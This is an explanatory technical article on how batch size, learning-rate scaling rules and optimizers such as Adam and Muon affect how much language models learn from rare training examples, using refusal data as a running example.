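# How very large batch sizes affect learning from rare safety-relevant training examples

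## Batch size, gradient noise and what counts as rare

Language models learn from examples in batches. The training program runs the model on one batch, calculates how the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) should change, and updates them once before moving on to the next batch. The batch size, B, is the number of examples in a batch. Developers choose it largely for speed, because many chips can share the work of one large batch. In the biggest training runs, batches now reach tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

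Some training examples matter far more than their number suggests. Suppose a developer has 100,000 questions with example answers, and 1,000 of those answers decline a dangerous request. At a batch size of 128, one pass through the data takes about 780 updates, and each batch holds 1.28 refusals on average. At 8,192, the same pass takes 12 or 13 updates, and each batch holds about 82 refusals on average. The question is whether the model learns to refuse equally well at both batch sizes, given the same data. The same question applies to demonstrations of honesty and to transcripts of people trying to break a model's safeguards (red-team transcripts). It also applies to documents planted by an attacker, though in that case the developer wants the rare examples to have no effect.

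In all of these cases, the rare fraction, p, is the share of examples that belong to the rare set, which is 0.01 for the refusals. The expected number of rare examples in a batch is pB.

### What happens in a training step

The loss measures how badly a model predicted an example, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient has one entry for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. In each step, the training program averages the gradients of the examples in the batch and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate controls how far they move. An epoch is one full pass through the training set.

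That recipe is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Most language-model developers use Adam, or its close variant AdamW, which also divides each parameter's update by the recent typical size of its gradient. When a batch is too big for the available memory, the program can process it in pieces and add up the gradients before taking a step, which is called gradient accumulation. For example, eight pieces of 16 examples make a batch of 128. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) advises against gradient accumulation for anyone not training on several devices, since the program could take a step after each piece instead.

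In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of web pages, code and other text. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller, curated set, such as instructions paired with good answers. The 100,000 examples above would be a fine-tuning set. Developers usually count a fine-tuning batch in examples and a pretraining batch in tokens.

### Why a larger batch is quieter

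Two batches of 128 from the same 100,000 examples will have somewhat different average gradients. That variation is gradient noise. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, set out the arithmetic. Let G be the gradient averaged over all the data, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients, which records how much they vary from one example to the next. The average over B independently drawn examples then has expected value G and covariance Σ/B. Going from 128 to 8,192 examples cuts the variance by a factor of 64 and the typical error by a factor of 8. (Sampling without replacement from a finite set of 100,000 takes roughly another 8% off the variance at the larger size.)

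The expected gradient does not depend on the batch size B. Refusals make up 1% of the examples in that average at either size, and a larger batch reduces only the noise around it.

With less scatter in the batch gradient, a developer can take longer steps. The options are to scale the learning rate in proportion to B, scale it with the square root of B, or leave it unchanged. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) argue for the square root in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from NVIDIA. An update is the learning rate η times the batch gradient, so its covariance is η²Σ/B, and holding that constant requires η to grow with √B. In the refusal example, the learning rate would be 8 times higher at the larger batch size under this rule and 64 times higher under the proportional rule. In the sweep in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning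 rate grew as B to the power 0.56 between 256,000 and 2 million tokens, which is close to the square root. The choice of rule matters a great deal for rare data because, with a dozen steps in an epoch, the length of each step largely determines how far the model can move.

### The critical batch size

Beyond some batch size, the reduction in gradient noise no longer justifies the extra examples. To find that point, McCandlish and colleagues approximated the loss near the current parameters with a quadratic and calculated how much a single step of the ideal size could reduce it. That reduction is the best possible reduction divided by (1 + N/B), where B is the batch size and N is the gradient noise scale. Doubling the batch size nearly doubles the progress per step when B is well below N, but achieves almost nothing when B is well above it. In its simple form the noise scale is tr(Σ)/|G|²,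 where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components and |G|² is the squared length of the mean gradient.

For whole training runs they proposed a trade-off curve. If S₀ is the smallest number of steps that can reach a given loss, and E₀ the smallest number of examples, then the steps S and examples E that a run really needs satisfy

(S/S₀ − 1)(E/E₀ − 1) = 1.

The critical batch size is E₀/S₀, the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps. A run at that size needs twice the minimum of both. At ten times the critical size, a run needs 1.1 times the minimum number of steps and 11 times the minimum number of examples. Across tasks from digit recognition to the video game Dota 2, the critical size ranged from 20 to more than 10 million, and the noise scale predicted it to within an order of magnitude. Batch size made little difference to progress per example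 in runs far below the critical size, or to progress per step in runs far above it.

This was the standard account for years, but its derivation assumes plain SGD and a loss surface that curves equally in every direction, and neither holds for a language model trained with Adam. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, therefore measured the critical batch size directly. They took checkpoints of the open language model OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. From each checkpoint they started several branches with different batch sizes, scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and trained every branch on 2 billion more tokens. The critical size at that checkpoint was the largest batch size whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes.

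The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. It changed in much the same way for both models. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model did not follow the same trend.

The growth of the critical batch size during training suggests increasing the batch size along with it, a practice known as batch-size warmup. Merrill and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model with 1,024 documents per batch, doubled that after 168 billion tokens and doubled it again after 503 billion. This took 43% fewer steps than a run that stayed at 1,024 and ended at a slightly lower loss (2.543 against 2.549). A run that used 4,096 from the start took 75% fewer steps and ended at 2.551.

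These differences are small, and the runs ranked differently on a narrower measure. The run with the small fixed batch was best at predicting the correct answers to a collection of question-answering tests, followed by the warmup run and then the run with the large fixed batch. There was only one run of each kind, so this is weak evidence, but it is relevant to rare data because the critical batch size is based on average loss. Suppose refusals make up 1% of the tokens, and a larger batch raises the loss on them by one unit, so that the model gives each correct token only about 37% of the probability it otherwise would. The average loss then rises by 0.01, which is within the tolerance of the branching test, so a batch can be safely below the critical size and still be bad for the refusals.

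In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) also challenge the older trade-off curve, which implies that a larger batch always needs more data to reach a given loss. They studied the schedule that many developers now use, in which the learning rate warms up, stays constant for most of the run and decays at the end. In their runs, with models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters and batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, smaller batches needed less data to reach a given loss early in training, but larger ones needed less later. They argue that at a constant learning rate, gradient noise eventually stops a small batch from reducing the loss any further. They replace the critical batch size with a minimum batch size for reaching a given loss and an optimal one that reaches it on the least data, both of which grow as training goes on.

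The refutation is weaker than it looks, because all the runs behind the new curve used one learning rate, a limitation that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The 2018 experiments tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size, and training with a small batch will stall at a learning rate that suits a bigger one. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) provides better evidence against the old curve. It fits a scaling law to AdamW runs with a learning-rate sweep for every combination of settings. The old curve implies that a batch of one makes the best use of data, but in Schaipp's fit the best batch size grows with the training set, roughly as the number of training tokens to the power 0.57. Marek and colleagues, however, found that very small batches did as well as larger ones or better, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, once they slowed the rate at which Adam discounts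 past gradients. It is still unsettled how small a batch can usefully be, but there is no similar dispute that, past some size, a larger batch wastes data.

### Batch sizes now in use

Batch sizes in reports published in 2026 vary widely. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens, with batches that work out to 2 to 8 million tokens. Because their batch sizes differed in the first phase, one model took about 3.5 million steps and the other 2 million. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives a batch size of about 17 million tokens for most of training. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), Tao, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI describe a batch-size warmup from about 1 million to about 25 million tokens. They caution that the critical batch size does not show which learning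 rate to use, and their tuning runs needed a small correction to the square-root rule.

Khona and colleagues also start from a baseline of 25 million tokens and tested batches of up to 100 million. AdamW got worse at the larger sizes, while Muon and SOAP, two newer optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole, held up. The largest workable batch size therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trains near the top of that range, mostly with Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a batch size of 75.5 million tokens for the smaller of its two models and a maximum of 94.4 million for the larger, which trained on 33 trillion tokens.

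Most of these are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks called experts. Each expert is therefore trained on a fraction of the batch, and only the parameters shared by all tokens are trained on the full batch. The larger DeepSeek model sends each token to 6 of 384 experts, so if the tokens are spread evenly, each expert receives about 1.5 million of the 94.4 million tokens.

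### Two meanings of "very large"

A batch can be very large relative to the critical batch size, so that extra examples bring little further progress, or relative to 1/p, so that nearly every batch contains many rare examples. At B = 1/p, a batch contains one rare example on average, and about 37% of batches contain none.

Both thresholds are versions of the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues noted that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales. If the refusals are a share p of the examples, and each has gradient r in a direction where all other examples have zero, then the mean gradient in that direction is pr, the variance is p(1 − p)r², and the noise scale is (1 − p)/p, or 99 for the refusal set. So 1/p is roughly the noise scale of the rare signal alone. This is a limiting case, because real refusals share most of their grammar and vocabulary with ordinary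 answers, but it explains why a threshold for the average loss can be far from the one that matters for a rare set.

In the fine-tuning example, 1/p is 100, so a batch of 128 is just above 1/p and a batch of 8,192 is about 82 times 1/p. Safety documents can be much rarer in pretraining. If 1,000 safety documents of 4,096 tokens each were scattered through Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion training tokens, one sequence in 1.7 million would be a safety document. The model's batch of 4,096 sequences is large by the first measure but tiny compared with a 1/p of 1.7 million. A safety document would appear about once in 420 steps, alone among thousands of ordinary sequences.

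Some people expect large batches to average rare signals away. If 1% of the training examples are refusals, some batches of 128 will happen to contain four or five, and those steps will lean towards refusing. In a batch of 8,192, the share of refusals is always close to 1%, so every step mostly follows the other 99% of the data. Others expect each example to count the same whatever the batch size. A batch gradient is a plain average, so over an epoch every refusal enters once, with the same weight as any other example, and a few long steps should add up to many short ones. The long steps match the short ones only if the learning rate rises in proportion to batch size and the gradients change little between one short step and the next.

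## One rare example in small and large batches: a worked calculation

A model with a single parameter is enough to test both expectations. The model below is invented, and the figures in this section without a source are calculated from it. Suppose a run trains on N examples, of which a fraction p is rare. The model's one parameter receives gradient g from every rare example and zero from all the others. The closest match in a real language model is the input embedding of a rare word (the list of numbers that represents it), which receives a gradient only when the word appears in the text.

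Let N be a million and p be 0.001, so the run contains 1,000 rare examples. With B = 100, the run takes 10,000 steps and each batch holds 0.1 rare examples on average. With B = 10,000, it takes 100 steps and each batch holds 10 on average.

### Plain gradient descent

The batch gradient for this parameter averages pg at any batch size. A step therefore moves the parameter by ηpg on average, where η is the learning rate, and the N/B steps of the run add up to

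total movement = ηpgN/B.

If the developer raises η in proportion to B, the batch size cancels and the total stays the same. If η stays fixed, the total falls as 1/B, which is a factor of 100 in the example. Under the square-root rule, it falls by a factor of 10. None of these factors involves p, so the total for a parameter that receives a gradient from every example falls just as much. The rare signal shrinks when the developer takes fewer steps without making them long enough to compensate; averaging alone does not erase it.

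In *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) trace the proportional rule to experiments from 2014 and 2017, and say that people wrongly believed for some years that theory supported the square-root rule for plain gradient descent. The square-root rule keeps the variance of a single step constant, but the variance of a whole run is (N/B) × η²Σ/B, and keeping that constant requires a learning rate proportional to B.

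### Adam

Adam divides the gradient by the square root of a running average of its past squares. Leave out momentum (Adam's averaging of the gradient itself) and suppose that the running average sits at its expected value. The batch gradient has mean pg, and its variance is the single-example variance from the previous section divided by B, or g²p(1 − p)/B. Its expected square is

g²(p² + p(1 − p)/B).

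When p is small, dividing pg by the square root of this gives an average step of about η√(pB/(1 + pB)), which doesn't depend on the size of g. If batches hold far more than one rare example on average, the parameter moves by nearly the full η at each step. If they hold far less than one, it moves by only about η√(pB).

Under the square-root rule, η = c√B for some constant c. Multiplying the average step by the N/B steps gives

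total movement = cN√(p/(1 + pB)).

This is flat while pB is well below 1 and falls as 1/√B once pB is well above 1. In the example, 1 + pB rises from 1.1 to 11, so the larger batch reduces this quantity by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, for the rare parameter. The reduction is a factor of 10 for a parameter that receives the same gradient from every example, which has no noise and moves by the full η at each step. The rare parameter has a smaller reduction because noise limited its average step to 30% of η at the small batch size. At the large batch size, its average step is 95% of η.

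With a fixed learning rate, the total movement is ηN√(p/(B(1 + pB))), which falls as 1/√B while pB is much less than 1 and as 1/B once pB is much greater than 1. The table shows how the total movement changes when B goes from 100 to 10,000.

| Learning-rate rule | Plain gradient descent, any parameter | Adam, rare parameter | Adam, noise-free common parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 times less | 32 times less | 100 times less |
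| Scaled with √B | 10 times less | 3.2 times less | 10 times less |
| Scaled with B | No change | 3.2 times more | No change |

For the refusals in the previous section, where p is 0.01, increasing the batch size from 128 to 8,192 reduces their effect by a factor of 6 under the square-root rule and 48 at a fixed learning rate.

Adam does not protect rare data in particular. The total under the square-root rule equals cN/√(B + (1 − p)/p), where (1 − p)/p is the noise scale of the rare signal from the previous section. The same formula works for any other parameter if its own noise scale replaces (1 − p)/p. A common parameter with a noise scale of a million would lose almost nothing as the batch size grew from 100 to 10,000, so the rare parameter's total would shrink relative to the common one's.

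### Where the square-root rule holds

Malladi and colleagues derived the square-root rule for Adam from nearly the same starting point, a constant average gradient plus random noise. When the noise dominates, Adam's denominator shrinks as 1/√B, so its steps along the average gradient lengthen by √B without any change to η. Raising η by another √B then makes up for taking fewer steps. In their tests, the rule kept results close across batch sizes, and perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on language tasks differed by at most 0.5. These results are averages over all the data.

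The derivation requires the noise to be much larger than the average gradient, which for the rare parameter means pB must be well below 1. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) gives the corresponding condition for a whole model, which is that the batch must be small compared with the critical batch size. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *Batch size invariant Adam*, remove the condition by changing the optimizer. Their version squares the gradients of small pieces of the batch and then averages the squares, whereas standard Adam averages the gradients before squaring. In the one-parameter model, the denominator then depends only on the size of the pieces, and the proportional rule preserves the total movement of every parameter, rare or common.

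The learning rates that work best in practice follow the square-root rule only loosely. Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, recover the rule from bounds on how fast training converges with a fixed number of tokens. In their small test on a 160-million-parameter model, however, the best of the rates they tried rose tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, as the batch grew from 32 to 512 sequences. The rule gives a fourfold increase, although the grid of rates was coarse. Marek and colleagues found a smaller increase than the rule gives on a 30-million-parameter model, where the best rate rose only about threefold between batches of 1 and 1,024, instead of 32-fold. With a threefold increase, a parameter rare enough for pB to stay well below 1 would move only about a tenth as far at the larger batch size as at the smaller one.

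In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tried 216 combinations of scaling rules for the Muon optimizer in language-model training. The best rules scaled the learning rate with the square root of batch size at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, but left it unchanged at 1 and 2 million. On an image task, the square-root rule did best overall. They explain the inconsistency with a model of a single direction in parameter space, where the best learning rate grows as √B while noise dominates and in proportion to B once the signal dominates. The rare parameter behaves similarly, since keeping its total movement constant takes a learning rate proportional to √(B(B + 1/p)). This is close to the square-root rule below B = 1/p and to the proportional rule above it. No single exponent therefore suits every parameter, and a developer who tunes for average loss at a very large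 batch size may end up near the fixed learning-rate rule, which is the worst in the table for rare data.

### Gaps longer than Adam's memory

The running average of squared gradients covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, where β₂ is the share of the average that Adam keeps at each step. In *Adam*, the paper that introduced the optimizer, Kingma and Ba (2014) suggested 0.999, which gives a memory of about 1,000 steps. Developers of large language models often choose 0.95, which gives 20 steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) list GPT-3 and the Llama models as examples in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*. In the pretraining case in the previous section, a safety document appeared about once in 420 steps. With a 20-step memory, the average decays to almost nothing long before the next one arrives.

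When a rare example arrives after such a gap, it supplies nearly all of the average that Adam uses to scale the update. Kingma and Ba describe this as the most severe case of sparsity. The example's gradient in the batch is g/B, the average becomes (1 − β₂)(g/B)², and the parameter moves by η/√(1 − β₂), or about 4.5η at β₂ = 0.95. With momentum, Adam spreads this movement over several steps. Both g and B cancel, so one safety document among 4,096 sequences moves this parameter as far as it would in a batch of 32. The cancellation fails only when g/B is so small that the constant Adam adds to the denominator, usually 10⁻⁸, starts to matter.

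Nearly every rare example is now the only one in its step, so the total is pNη/√(1 − β₂). This total does not depend on B at a fixed learning rate, and it grows as √B if the developer applies square-root scaling only to the learning rate. A larger batch therefore does not reduce the rare parameter's total here, unlike in the table's first row.

In *CowClip*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion for models that predict clicks on advertisements. Most parameters in these models are embeddings of particular users or products, many of which rarely occur. They trained with Adam and scored the model by the percentage chance that it ranks a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. When they increased the batch from 1,024 to 8,192, the score fell by about 0.2 points under both the square-root and the proportional rule. A fixed rate for all parameters did worse, though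 the paper reports drops of both 0.45 and 3.21 points for what appears to be the same setting. When they merged all but the three most common values of each field, the drop under the two scaling rules shrank to 0.01 points, which is good evidence that rare values caused it.

Their remedy includes a fixed learning rate for the embeddings alone. Its derivation does not divide a lone example's gradient by the batch size B, so it fails for plain gradient descent. Adam cancels that division when the gaps between appearances of the example are long, so the conclusion still holds in that case.

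Marek and colleagues propose keeping the length of Adam's memory fixed in tokens instead of steps. When the batch size changes from B to B*, their rule replaces β₂ with β₂ raised to the power B*/B, so a value of 0.95 at a batch size of 512 becomes 0.9999 at a batch size of 1. With this rule, batches of 16 and 32 matched batches of 128 and 256, which had done better in an earlier study. The full rule of Malladi and colleagues multiplies 1 − β₂ by the same factor as the batch size, which has almost the same effect.

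This matters for isolated rare examples because η/√(1 − β₂) stays constant when η grows with √B and 1 − β₂ grows with B. The square-root rule then preserves the rare parameter's movement whether the gaps are longer or shorter than Adam's memory, as long as pB is well below 1. But at very large batch sizes, there is little room left to lower β₂. Starting from 0.95, β₂ must fall to 0.44 for a batch 16 times larger and to 0.04 for one 64 times larger, at which point that memory covers little beyond the current batch. Marek and colleagues measured average loss and did not test rare examples separately, but they cite an earlier finding that raising β₂ during training improved performance on rare token embeddings.

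### Parameters shared with common data

Few parameters in a language model are affected only by rare examples. Suppose ordinary examples also contribute random gradients to the rare parameter, with an average of zero and a standard deviation one-tenth the size of g. This raises the noise scale from about 1,000 to about 11,000. With Adam and the square-root rule, the rare examples now move the parameter only about a third as far at B = 100 as they did before. Increasing the batch size to B = 10,000 then reduces this movement by a factor of 1.4, instead of 3.2 without the added noise. Noise from ordinary data therefore makes the rare examples move the parameter less, but also makes that movement less sensitive to batch size.

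Ordinary examples may instead push steadily in the opposite direction. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, constructed a case in which a parameter receives a large gradient C at every third step and −1 at the other two. For any C above 2, the average gradient has the same sign as the large one. Adam with a short enough memory still moves the parameter in the wrong direction, because it divides the large gradient by roughly its own size, which makes that step smaller than the two opposing steps combined. With C = 10 and no momentum, each three-step cycle moves the parameter about 0.7η in the wrong direction.

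A larger batch solves this problem. If all three examples are in one batch, the gradient is (10 − 2)/3 at every step and Adam moves the right way. Zhang and colleagues proved a more general result, that on a given problem Adam converges to a good region once β₂ exceeds a threshold, and that the threshold is higher for smaller batches. So averaging can preserve the effect of a rare example if its gradient is large enough to determine the sign of the average. If pg is smaller than the opposing average, the parameter follows the ordinary data, and a larger batch makes it do so more consistently. In that case, large batches do drown out refusals, as some people expect.

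### Clipping and curvature

Most training programs clip gradients, which means they scale down the whole batch gradient if its length exceeds a threshold. This can affect rare examples more in small batches. Suppose the threshold is 1, a rare example's gradient has length 200, and the ordinary gradients nearly cancel. In a batch of 100, one rare example contributes a length of 2, and clipping halves it. In a batch of 10,000, ten rare examples together contribute 0.2, which is not clipped. Under plain gradient descent, the small batch therefore loses half of the rare signal. Under Adam, clipping does not shrink an isolated example's update to a parameter that only rare examples move, because Adam divides the gradient by the root of its average square, which clipping reduces by the same factor.

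Clipping can also do harm at large batch sizes when gradients differ greatly in size, because a few large ones determine how much the rest are scaled down. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary clipping gave a score of 80.6 at a batch size of about 8,000 but only 77.2 at about 128,000. They replaced the shared threshold with a separate one for each embedding, proportional to how often its user or product occurs in the batch and to the embedding's length. This raised the score at the larger size to 80.9, slightly above the 80.8 of the original small-batch training.

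The one-parameter model also holds g constant, but a real gradient shrinks as the model learns and reverses if a step overshoots. Let each example's loss be a quadratic with curvature a. At each step, a parameter that every example affects closes a fraction ηa of the distance to its best value, while the rare parameter closes only ηpa. Plain gradient descent without momentum becomes unstable when ηa exceeds 2, so the curvature of the common directions limits the learning rate. With p = 0.001, the rare parameter can therefore close at most 0.2% of its remaining distance per step, or 18% over the 100 steps available at B = 10,000. With B = 100 there are 10,000 steps, and ηa = 0.3 is enough to close 95%. To match that at B = 10,000, the proportional rule would need ηa = 30, which is 15 times the stability limit.

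Marek and colleagues suspect a related problem makes large batches sensitive to their settings, since longer steps use the gradient further from where it was computed. Dang and colleagues have direct evidence that curvature matters. They raised the batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens partway through training, using the square-root rule, and the loss rose relative to a run that kept the small batch. Keeping small-batch updates in only the 768 most sharply curved of about 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of that gap for most of the run, until the learning rate decayed. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%. But the sharply curved directions are the ones that matter most for average loss. A direction that only rare examples affect has a curvature of pa in the average loss, so the average loss is nearly flat along it and slow progress in that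 direction would barely change it.

### What to record in an experiment

The calculation, like any comparison of batch sizes, depends on three things. The first is the number of rare examples seen, counting repeats, which is pN. The second is the number of steps that contain at least one rare example. A batch contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B, so the expected number of such steps is (N/B)(1 − (1 − p)^B). In the example, this is about 950 at B = 100 and 100 at B = 10,000. The third is the learning-rate rule, along with β₂ if the optimizer is Adam.

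Experiments that fix the number of epochs can easily disagree with those that fix the number of steps. With fixed epochs, the model in the example still sees 1,000 rare examples at the larger batch size, but they appear in about a tenth as many steps. With steps fixed at 10,000, the model sees 100,000 rare examples at the larger batch size, and almost every step contains some.

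## Rare words under full-batch gradient descent, Adam and Muon

The largest possible batch is the whole training set. The gradient then has no noise, and a word that makes up one token in 100,000 contributes exactly that share of it at every step. If large batches average rare signals away, the effect should be strongest here. Researchers have trained small language models this way, mainly to find out why Adam does so much better on language than plain gradient descent, and found that rare words are a large part of the reason.

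### Training without gradient noise

One explanation for Adam's advantage was that language data produces noisy gradients, with occasional very large errors, which Adam handles better. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*. They trained two image classifiers and three language models at five batch sizes each, going up to the full dataset to remove the noise. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, the batch ranged from 16 to 26,520 sequences of 35 tokens. They tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size.

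On the language tasks, the gap between SGD and Adam widened as the batch grew, whereas it should have shrunk if noise were the cause. SGD made about the same progress per step at most batch sizes, so the extra examples were largely wasted, but Adam needed fewer steps to reach a given loss with larger batches.

They also tried sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same fixed amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Adam becomes sign descent if it keeps no record of past gradients. Sign descent was the worst method at small batch sizes, but with the full batch it closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam. This fits the calculation in the previous section, where Adam's average step approaches the full learning rate once a batch holds many rare examples.

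These runs support the conclusion that averaging gradients over the whole dataset does not stop Adam from learning, but they do not show that large batches use data efficiently. In the Penn Treebank comparison, every run stopped after 3,200 to 3,320 steps. By then the smallest-batch run had gone through the data twice and the full-batch run 3,200 times, so the full-batch model had seen each rare word 1,600 times as often.

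### Loss by word frequency

In next-token prediction, each token in the vocabulary is a class, or possible answer. These classes are severely imbalanced because the kth most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. A few words are very common, but the thousands of rare ones together make up much of any text.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, measured how this affects training. They trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. They sorted the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens by frequency and divided it into groups that each covered about 10% of the data. The grouping had no effect on training.

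With SGD, the loss fell on common tokens and barely moved on rare ones. After 15,000 steps, the loss on the rarest 10% of the data was still higher than before training began. With Adam, the loss fell in every frequency group. The same pattern appeared on held-out text, so Adam's improvement on rare words was not merely memorization of the training set.

A one-layer transformer trained on the full batch showed the same split between SGD and Adam, so the split isn't explained by small batches, many of which contain no examples of a given rare word. Kunstner and colleagues also reproduced the problem with images. They started with about 5,000 images of each handwritten digit and added 10,240 new classes of five images each, made by stamping barcodes on copies, so that about half of the images belonged to rare classes. Full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam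 learned both halves. When they trained on the barcoded images alone, so that all classes were the same size, gradient descent fitted them within 200 steps. This is good evidence that the imbalance, not the difficulty of the barcodes, caused the failure.

### Why gradient descent is slow on rare classes

Their explanation starts from a simplified loss in which each class k has its own parameter and its own quadratic loss, weighted by the class's share of the data, π_k. After t steps at learning rate α, the parameter's distance from its best value has shrunk to

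(1 − απ_k)^t

of what it was. As with the curvature limit in the previous section, the most common class caps α. If the most common word makes up 5% of tokens and a rare one 0.001%, a learning rate that fits the common word in a single step leaves the rare one needing about 3,500 steps to get halfway, whatever the batch size. Sign descent removes π_k from the step, so every class moves at the same speed.

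Kunstner and colleagues also proved a version of this for the loss used to train language models, in an idealized case where each class has its own input. Under gradient descent, the loss on class k falls as 1/(π_k t), so a word that is 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to learn. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on frequency.

Gradient descent does eventually learn the rare classes, although in one of the paper's linear models the loss on the rarest classes fell below its starting value only after 1,000 full-batch steps. Class imbalance does no harm when the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, because the model can learn each example independently. The inputs to a transformer's last layer tend to point in similar directions, which may be why language models show the effect so clearly.

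If low frequency is the problem, giving rare classes more weight should help. With SGD, multiplying each class's loss by 1/√π_k consistently improved the ordinary, unweighted loss, but the stronger weight 1/π_k sometimes made it worse. Adding either weighting to Adam brought no improvement over Adam alone. Extra weight on rare examples may therefore not help a developer who already uses Adam, at least when those examples are hard to learn only because they are rare.

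### How Muon equalizes directions

Muon goes further than Adam by rescaling a whole weight matrix at once. In the NVIDIA study, it held up better than AdamW at very large batch sizes.

The gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and a singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple patterns:

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern links an input direction v to an output direction u, and its singular value s gives its strength. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. At each step, Muon adds the new gradient to a decaying total of past gradients, splits that total into patterns and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. It then moves the weights by the learning rate times the result. Exact decomposition would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with about five rounds of matrix multiplication.

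Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, connect this to rare facts. They model parts of a transformer as an associative memory, a matrix that turns the representation of a question into the representation of its answer. Each fact adds one pattern to the gradient, in proportion to the fact's frequency. If the capital of France comes up 1,000 times as often as the boiling point of thulium, the first gradient descent step strengthens the common fact 1,000 times as much. Muon strengthens both equally if they use perpendicular directions.

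Adam equalizes the entries of the matrix, which has the same effect only when different facts occupy different entries. Wang and colleagues proved that Muon learns perpendicular facts evenly however the model represents them, while Adam can learn them evenly or very unevenly depending on the representation. Their proof simplifies Adam to sign descent.

They tested this by training a model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about fictional people. The most common person had 196,608 training examples, and the 16,384 rarest had six each. SGD, Adam and Muon all reached near-perfect accuracy on the common people. On the rare ones, Adam beat SGD, and Muon clearly beat Adam and varied less between runs. Most of the gain remained when they used Muon only for the feed-forward layers and for the value and output matrices of the attention layers, where earlier research suggests that models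 store facts. In ordinary pretraining at the same model size, this partial Muon setup had a validation loss of 3.59, compared with 3.57 for full Muon and 3.92 for Adam.

The standard version of Muon still trains the token embeddings and the output layer with Adam, so a rare word's own embedding gets no direct benefit from Muon. The Adam calculation in the previous section still applies to it.

### Muon's advantage at large batch sizes

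*Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) compares batch sizes, which Wang and colleagues did not do. It uses theory and synthetic data to analyze how many facts a single training step can store in a d-by-d matrix when the i-th most common fact appears with frequency proportional to i^(−α). The facts have random representations instead of perpendicular ones, so the matrix can hold many more than d facts.

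Up to constants and logarithmic factors, one step of SGD stores the smaller of d^(1/(2α)) and B^(1/α) facts, where B is the batch size. One step of Muon stores the smaller of d^(1+1/(2α)) and B^(1/α). For d = 1,024 and α = 1.5, both store about 10 facts with a batch of 32 examples. With 1,000 examples, SGD still stores about 10 and Muon about 100. With a million, SGD still stores about 10 and Muon about 10,000, which is close to its limit.

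The term B^(1/α) is roughly the rank of the rarest fact that a batch can be expected to contain, where pB is about 1. Until Muon reaches its capacity, it can learn in a single step nearly every fact that appears in the batch, and a larger batch contains rarer facts. SGD gains almost nothing from them. This is the clearest theoretical case in which a larger batch helps rare examples, but it compares only single steps.

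With a fixed amount of data, a larger batch also means fewer steps. Muon does not compensate for this, because its update is the same size whether the gradient is large or small. At a fixed learning rate, the total movement along a consistent direction therefore falls in proportion to the number of steps. A fixed learning rate did best at the largest batch sizes in Dang and colleagues' language-model tests.

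Other theoretical work also found that Muon evens out learning. In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived the same 1/(pt) rate for gradient descent as Kunstner and colleagues, and showed that under Muon the loss on every fact falls exponentially at nearly the same rate. Their analysis used perpendicular representations and the exact average gradient, which corresponds to a full batch. Their experiments on imbalanced classification and small-scale pretraining supported the theory. They also found that sign descent could match Muon only if it was given in advance the directions that keep the facts separate.

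Muon's advantage may not last through a long run. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of repeated steps, SGD eventually matched Muon's rate of progress, and both approached the same maximum capacity. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues in which a simplified Muon did better on minority groups early in training. Making updates completely even may also not be ideal. *HTMuon* (2026) notes that well-trained networks often have a few strong directions and many weak ones, and it makes Muon's updates less even to improve training.

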